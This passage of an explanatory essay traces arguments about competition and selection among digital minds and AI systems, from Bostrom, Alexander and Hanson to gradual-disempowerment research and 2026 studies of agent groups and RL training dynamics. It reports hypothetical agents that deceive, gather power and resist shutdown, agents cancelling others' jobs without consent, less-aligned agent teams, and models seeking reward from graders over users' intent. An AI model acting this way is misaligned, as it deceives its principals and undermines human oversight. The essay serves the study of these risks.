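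Competition has not yet removed everything we value, and Alexander gives four reasons:

- Resources are plentiful for now. When a dead whale sinks to the seabed, the first animals to find it feast until others arrive and multiply. Alexander thinks that Hanson's dream time is a feast of this kind. Minds that copy themselves could soon use up any surplus.
- Bodies have limits. A slave owner who denies his slaves food and sleep gets less work from them, and human reproduction is slow. Machines that never sleep remove the first limit, and copying removes the second.
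- Competitors often have to satisfy people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia must please American customers and attract Ethiopian workers. But it may use a pesticide that harms customers without their knowledge, and it will not need the workers once a robot can pick coffee.
- People can coordinate through laws, professional codes, religions or friendships, which change what it pays to do. Technology might strengthen this restraint, since the internet helps people to organize. It also brings better propaganda and untraceable trade, and humans could not enforce rules on a superintelligence that held most of the power.

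Like Bostrom, Alexander doubts that one country could hold out against competition alone. He thinks that unless people make an extraordinary effort, either a superintelligence will probably remake the universe in pursuit of some arbitrary goal, or Hanson's ems will edit away even the desire for human values, and perhaps consciousness. His remedy is a "gardener", a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress competition everywhere. This would be a benevolent version of Bostrom's singleton.

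### Steel and mining robots

In his 2016 post *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander looks more closely at the need to satisfy people. He imagines one company that buys steel and sells mining robots, and another that buys mining robots and sells steel. Each is the other's customer, so they could keep trading and expanding across the universe even if no human wanted steel or robots.

He then argues against his own example. The first companies must sell to humans, the next must sell to companies that sell to humans, and nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one, so such loops should arise only by accident. But such accidents do happen. Two bidding algorithms once kept responding to each other until a book about the genetics of flies cost over $20 million. Small errors could also add up if a hundred companies stood between a mine and the final human customer. If each company kept 99 percent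 of its customer's real purpose (an invented figure), only about 37 percent would remain at the end.

Alexander does not expect this future, because he thinks superintelligence would arrive before such an economy could develop. The example still adds to the story of the rats by showing that value could disappear without any change in human tastes, if the people who had those tastes were no longer the customers. A loop would also owe nothing to human shareholders, so it could reinvest everything and outgrow companies that had to pay shareholders. It would then behave like one of Bostrom's fitness-maximizers, even though nobody designed it as one.

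### How perfect is the competition?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has objected that Moloch has not won, because real competition is rarely perfect. In the economic model of perfect competition, many sellers offer identical goods, buyers know every price, and newcomers can enter freely. Any seller who spends money on something that does not help sell the product goes out of business. In a real market, a café with loyal customers can keep a piano that does not pay for itself. Hanson's estimate of em wages leaves similar room for such spending, since an em that earned twice its running cost could spend half its income on music.

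Alexander could answer that digital workers would fit the model much better than cafés do. Copies of one worker are identical, and an owner can add another trained worker at once. Selection also requires only a lasting advantage, not perfect competition. If the fitness-maximizers in the earlier illustration had an advantage of 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent, they would need about 9,200 copying cycles to take over instead of 188. At one cycle a day, 9,200 cycles would take about 25 years.

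So imperfect competition would protect eudaemonic agents in the long run only if the advantage sometimes vanished or reversed. This might happen while new kinds of work kept appearing. But Hanson predicts in the *Introduction* to his book that innovation will eventually slow almost to nothing, and that our distant descendants will then become extremely well adapted to a stable world.

### Four billion years of competition

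Hanson replied to the essay on Moloch some years later, after the philosopher Agnes Callard asked him to comment on it. He took "Moloch" to mean competition, and objected that Alexander has no empirical or theoretical proof that it will end all value. Competition has governed life on Earth for four billion years, and creatures with brains for at least half a billion. Hanson judges that their lives have been worth living on average, as have those of about a hundred billion humans. (Bostrom, who stresses how much suffering evolution has caused, might not grant this.)

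Of Bostrom's two reasons for distrusting the past, the observation selection effect applies less here. It might explain why we find a history without extinction, but it does not explain music, since intelligent observers could presumably have evolved without any. The historical record is therefore some evidence against the story of the rats. Foragers lived near subsistence and still had music, dance, art and stories, so poverty and competition do not always remove such things, though farming did reduce the time people spent on them.

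His other reason, that conditions can change, is much stronger. No creature in the past could copy itself at will or edit out its own desires. A forager who was bored by music, for example, could not make a thousand adult copies with the same trait in a day. The record Hanson cites is therefore little evidence about the combination of copying and editing that worries Alexander most.

Hanson objects to the gardener as well. He would consider creating one if we could do it easily and reliably, but he sees enormous risks in making a single AI grow explosively, conquer everything and remain under control. He also fears that any global system might rot, destroy itself, or forbid expansion to distant places it could not easily govern. He thinks competition between the largest systems has so far been the only robust remedy for rot and self-destruction.

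He would rather test solutions on a small scale and let the successful ones spread. That might work for some of Alexander's examples, such as hospitals whose record systems cannot exchange data, because hospitals that joined a better system would benefit. It would not help a colony of ems that produced less because it kept its music, even if the colony was happy with the experiment. Hanson acknowledges in the *Introduction* that stopping selection would require forceful global control of almost all reproduction, and that weaker limits may favor those best at evading them. Bostrom and Alexander would agree, but Hanson does not think the danger is great enough to justify attempting such control.

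### Which changes in values are losses?

Hanson is calm partly because he accepts modest "value drift". Creatures have so far gotten what they want partly because evolution has changed what they want. He expects our descendants to end up valuing reproduction directly, after which their values need never change again. In his milder example, people who communicate by text instead of speech lose interest in music and put their art into text. Few people would risk everything to prevent that, and hardly anyone wants to fix styles of music or dress forever. Hanson therefore asks which values Alexander wants to preserve, and at what level of abstraction.

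Alexander had partly answered this in *Book Review*. He concedes that our ancestors would have been horrified by us, and that a utilitarian could hardly object to a world in which everyone is happy to work eighteen hours a day. But he points out that *Brave New World* also has full employment and plenty of food. He suspects that people who say they welcome any future values are imagining values slightly more progressive than their own. He writes that his own values may be provincial and arbitrary, but that he would defend them anyway. Hanson responds in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander seems to endorse the usual forager value of leisure.

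That response answers a complaint about long hours better than one about edited minds. Hanson's advice to consult the residents has the same weakness. It helps when a way of life is merely unfamiliar, since a farmer could have explained the benefits of a harvest to a forager, but it fails if somebody has edited the residents to approve. An em whose employer controlled its reward center might report that it was good to be an em, whatever else its life lacked.

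Hanson does not defend a society without consciousness, in which there would be nobody to consult. He says only that we have no good reason to think competition would lead to it more reliably than a ruling AI would. He and Alexander disagree most about futures in which minds still have experiences but want little except work or offspring. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written almost fifteen years after his original essay, Hanson still treats our maladaptive culture as a problem, but he admits that he had not thought much about how hard and painful it might be to bring strong selection back.

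## From lost value to lost human influence, 2019 to 2026

The competitors in the older debate were mostly emulations, which nobody could build. From 2019 onward, writers on AI risk applied similar reasoning to companies that use machine learning. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A police force, for example, can more easily train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. As such systems make more of society's decisions, measurable goals could crowd out what people want, until people can no longer change direction. In 2021 the researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another, like the steel and robot companies in Alexander's example. In his scenario, nobody intends harm, but the companies gradually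 use up things that humans need and machines do not, such as drinking water.

### Selection among AI products

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies evolutionary theory directly to the AI systems that people buy and use. He argues that AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection, in the form that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave them:

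- Individuals vary. A bank, an army and a person who wants an assistant have different needs, so they will adapt AI agents to different goals.
- New versions resemble old ones. Developers usually modify earlier models, and even when they train a model from scratch they reuse designs and data that worked before.
- Some variants spread faster than others. Customers prefer certain AI agents, and competitors imitate the successful ones.

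The speed of selection depends on the number of generations, and Hendrycks notes that AI systems modifying their own successors could go through many generations in a few minutes.

Web browsers already meet the three conditions. Internet Explorer became slow and insecure, people stopped using it, and Microsoft now promotes a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. But this selection was good for users, so the conditions alone do not show that selection among AI systems would be harmful. Hendrycks therefore needs the further claim that selection tends to favor selfishness. By this he means behavior that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mother will then mate sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear.

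In Hendrycks's main story, which he calls hypothetical, most companies instruct their AI agents not to break the law, but a few instruct theirs not to get caught breaking it. Those agents may seldom commit a crime, but they do better than the others whenever they can profit from an undetected one. One company checks its AI's advertisements for a year, finds no mistakes, and stops checking to save money. Hendrycks expects the agents that spread to be useful, or appear useful, and to be willing to deceive people and gather power. They would also resist being switched off, for example by making themselves essential to a power grid or appealing to human compassion.

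This further claim is much less secure than the three conditions. A company might welcome an agent that deceives regulators, but it has good reason to get rid of one that deceives the company itself. Selection would favor agents that are honest with the companies buying them for as long as those companies could detect lies, and Hendrycks's case depends on competition reducing their ability or willingness to check. He also considers whether AI systems would keep humans involved because varied groups make better decisions. He thinks they might at first, but that once AI is better at everything, humans would be like toddlers on a jury, who add variety but do not improve the verdict.

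### Why institutions serve people

Browsers improved because users could switch between them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why people have this kind of power over much larger systems, and how they could lose it without any AI seizing control. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, strike and boycott, but largely because these systems cannot function without human work, spending and consent. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

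In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and for over a century about 60 percent of GDP has gone to paying for labor. Customers can buy coffee because growers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and customers have money mainly because they work too. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones. A person using a calculator still has to know what to calculate. If AI can do both kinds of task, most people stop earning wages, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

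Several pressures push companies in this direction. A company that insists on close human supervision decides more slowly than its competitors. Employers must also pay taxes on human workers and follow safety rules that hardly apply to AI. And if people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer will spend years training for it, which makes replacement more likely.

Culture also depends on people, since they carry its ideas and customs. Kulveit and colleagues treat these as variants that compete to spread, an approach they take from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution. Harmful ideas have often spread, but an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens if AI systems can invent ideas, pass them on and act on them. An early, mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's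 Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behavior in another company's model.

The need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials has encouraged governments to educate their citizens and give them political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. AI could put every government in that position by generating most of its tax revenue. Even dictators have so far needed people to carry out their orders, and human police and soldiers can refuse. AI could take their place and help governments stop protests before they begin.

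### How the safeguards weaken one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. A healthy state could correct the economy, and a healthy culture could correct the state, but economic power can also distort both. The tobacco industry, for example, used its wealth for decades to shape policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI would have the same means and a similar motive.

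Even a successful correction may move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Nobody is poor, but citizens depend on the government's payments and it no longer needs their taxes. If it also regulates AI-made culture, it gains power over how citizens understand the world. Giving citizens more control over the government would guard against that, but any influence AI-made culture has already had on their opinions would then affect the government's decisions.

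This is also a problem for Bostrom's 2004 proposal to tax the most efficient minds and subsidize eudaemonic ones. The subsidy would keep the eudaemonic minds alive, but it would also make them dependent on whoever collected the tax.

The possible outcomes resemble Bostrom's two senses of "outcompeted". In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks toward zero. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are artistically more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities, even though the economy is rich.

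### Human influence and Bostrom's concern with value

*Gradual Disempowerment* cites *Superintelligence* on existential risk in general, on the advantage to states of adopting AI early, and on states that might come to see people as a nuisance. These citations do not show that its main argument came from "Evolution is not necessarily up", though the two are similar. The paper draws more specifically on Hanson and Alexander, citing Hanson on how easily AI workers can multiply and Alexander on AI systems that effectively own themselves.

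The two arguments differ first in what might be lost. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with human influence, and would count its permanent loss as a catastrophe even if people lived as well as they do today. Bostrom is concerned with value of any kind. If joyful digital minds ran the world and filled it with music but ignored what humans wanted, what Kulveit and colleagues fear would have happened, but what Bostrom fears would not. Conversely, humans might keep control of an economy whose digital workers led miserable lives.

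The two arguments also differ in who competes. In Bostrom's, digital minds compete for resources, or their owners choose which of them to copy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, companies, states and ideas compete, and AI helps them get ahead. The paper's argument therefore depends on AI being able to do almost everything people do at a lower cost, not on a Malthusian wage or a view about consciousness.

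Making AI obey its owner would not be enough to prevent either outcome. Kulveit and colleagues stress that institutions can drift away from human interests even while every AI system does exactly as instructed, because competition affects the people who give the instructions. An owner in Bostrom's economy might ask for the cheapest contract-checker and get one that never listens to music. Obedience would still help humans in Bostrom's argument, since their savings would be safer with machines that reliably served them. Obedience matters more to Hendrycks, who worries about agents that escape human control, but he thinks competitors without scruples could still defeat well-behaved agents.

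### Objections and replies

One objection is that humanity has never controlled its own future and so cannot lose control of it. As Assadi observed, nobody chose farming for the species. Kulveit and colleagues, who do not claim that institutions have ever been fully satisfactory or just, point out that even the worst regimes relied on people, who therefore kept some influence, and that a system which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove this limit on how badly a system can treat people. The reply is convincing about absolute disempowerment, where survival is at stake, but less so about relative disempowerment, because many people have little say in large decisions now and might reasonably accept less in return for great wealth.

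*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that technical progress in AI will continue without interruption. If progress stopped while companies still needed human judgment for some essential tasks, the people who did those tasks could demand a great deal in return. But only a lasting interruption would remove the danger. A ten-year delay would postpone it, and would help only if people used the time well.

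People might also protect themselves with loyal AI advisers that warn them and bargain for them. But companies would have an advantage, because a company can run thousands of agents that share its records and work toward a single goal, while a million citizens' agents would follow a million different sets of instructions.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked a question closer to Bostrom's in a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*. He supposed that human labor was obsolete and that people had solved the technical problem of making AI do what they want. Even then, he argued, agents who care about consciousness, beauty or preventing suffering might lose to "locust-like" rivals who pursue growth and power for their own sake. Good agents could compete just as hard until they were safe, as Assadi suggested, but this would fail if years of single-minded growth changed what they wanted, or if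 others could seize what they had saved. One commenter on the talk, among the few people in this debate to offer a figure, estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value, and thought that serious precautions would be necessary if attackers in space had the advantage over defenders.

In his later book *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom mostly sets the danger aside. He supposes that the arrival of superintelligence goes well and asks what would give life meaning once nobody needed to work.

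### Loyal agents in a group

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital, and tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. The experiments published in 2026 are far smaller, but they test some of the mechanisms.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared groups in which each user had a separate AI agent with a single agent that served everyone. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models, usually running each scenario 20 times. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted jobs done overnight, but their shared computing budget could not cover them all. In one of these scenarios the jobs needed 288 million tokens, the units of text that a model produces, and the budget was 100 million. The results for Claude Opus 5, whose agents could message one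 another, were typical. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible, and the third gives the percentage of urgent patients seen in time without another patient losing out:

| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a release queue | 92% | 81% |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% |

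In the fourth setting, which involved group meals and trips, the single agent honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the groups did.

Rivalry does not explain much of this. As groups with a shared budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the meals and trips, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often hadn't seen it yet. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models did cancel or shrink other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. But runs with this interference usually scored higher, so it was not a multipolar trap.

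Fairly simple measures helped. Adding an agent that led the team and aimed for the most valuable result made groups of four and eight do better than the single agent. Better instructions raised the clinic's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The experiment supports the claim that loyal agents can serve people badly as a group, but it is very weak evidence about a whole economy, because nobody copied the successful agents or discarded the others, and the researchers could appoint a leader, whereas rival companies and states have no one to do that for them.

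Copies that think alike may also underuse the resources available to them. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose one of two services or waited. They could complete all eight available jobs if at least six agents chose one service and at least two chose the other. If they chose independently with the best possible odds, they would complete 7.4 jobs on average. When the agents all saw the same record of past successes, they left capacity unused. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the loss.

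*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a mathematical model of selection among copies of an AI agent. Humans reward one of two actions in each generation, and the copies that chose the other action disappear. If humans reward the first action with probability *p*, and a fraction *f* of the copies take it, the population's long-run growth depends on *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*), which is greatest when *f* = *p*. If *p* is 0.8, for example, the population grows fastest in the long run when 80 percent of its copies take the first action. A population that always took it would die out the first time humans rewarded the other. So competition could preserve some variety even among copies, though nothing in the model makes that variety valuable.

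Competition does more damage if the traits people dislike make a group more effective. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in consulting and software development. The teams' solutions were more useful but less aligned, even though each member was an aligned model. A company that chose its AI workers by results alone would tend to choose the teams. The study did not test whether real companies would do so, or whether customers and courts would punish them for it.

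### Which traits spread in training

Selection also happens inside the training of a single model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behavior that earns reward more likely. Researchers have begun to describe this with the Price equation, which Hendrycks also uses. When individuals pass a trait on unchanged, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where *z* is the trait, *w* is fitness and a bar marks an average. A trait spreads if it goes along with fitness, even if it does not cause it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of a model's answers contain a joke. The jokes earn nothing, but the answers that contain them happen to be better, so training gives those answers 1.5 times the weight of the others. The covariance is then 0.08 and average fitness is 1.1, so the share of answers with jokes rises by about 7 percentage points, to 27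 percent.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this in a very simple simulated learner. A trait that never earned reward still spread when it was correlated with quality, and it declined when the correlation was negative. If no action displayed the trait, it could not spread. Play might therefore survive in digital minds for some time without being useful. But it would be protected only until someone found a way to remove it and keep the quality, and once it was completely gone, selection alone could not bring it back.

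A more worrying trait is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to score well with whatever grades it instead of doing the task its users intended. Unlike a habit suited to one task, which is useless in most others, guessing what the grader will reward is useful in every task. In *Physics of RL*, a toy model, sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a general method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on real models. It likewise predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in every task, including reward-seeking.

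The evidence on whether this happens in practice is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found earlier in 2026 that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in training sided more with their grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. The LessWrong user vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model, but did not find it. One small study of a different model cannot refute the original result, but it suggests that reward-seeking is not inevitable.

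Developers can also change what training favors. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behavior gains weight in proportion to how common it already is, multiplied by how much better than average it scores. At first, a behavior found in 10 percent of attempts gains ten times as much weight per round as one with the same advantage found in 1 percent. The developers used this rule to predict how behaviors would spread, and they correctly predicted that changing the reward would suppress misbehavior. This is a small example of Bostrom's remedy of changing the fitness function. It worked because one developer controlled the reward, which nobody does in a market of rival companies or among rival states.
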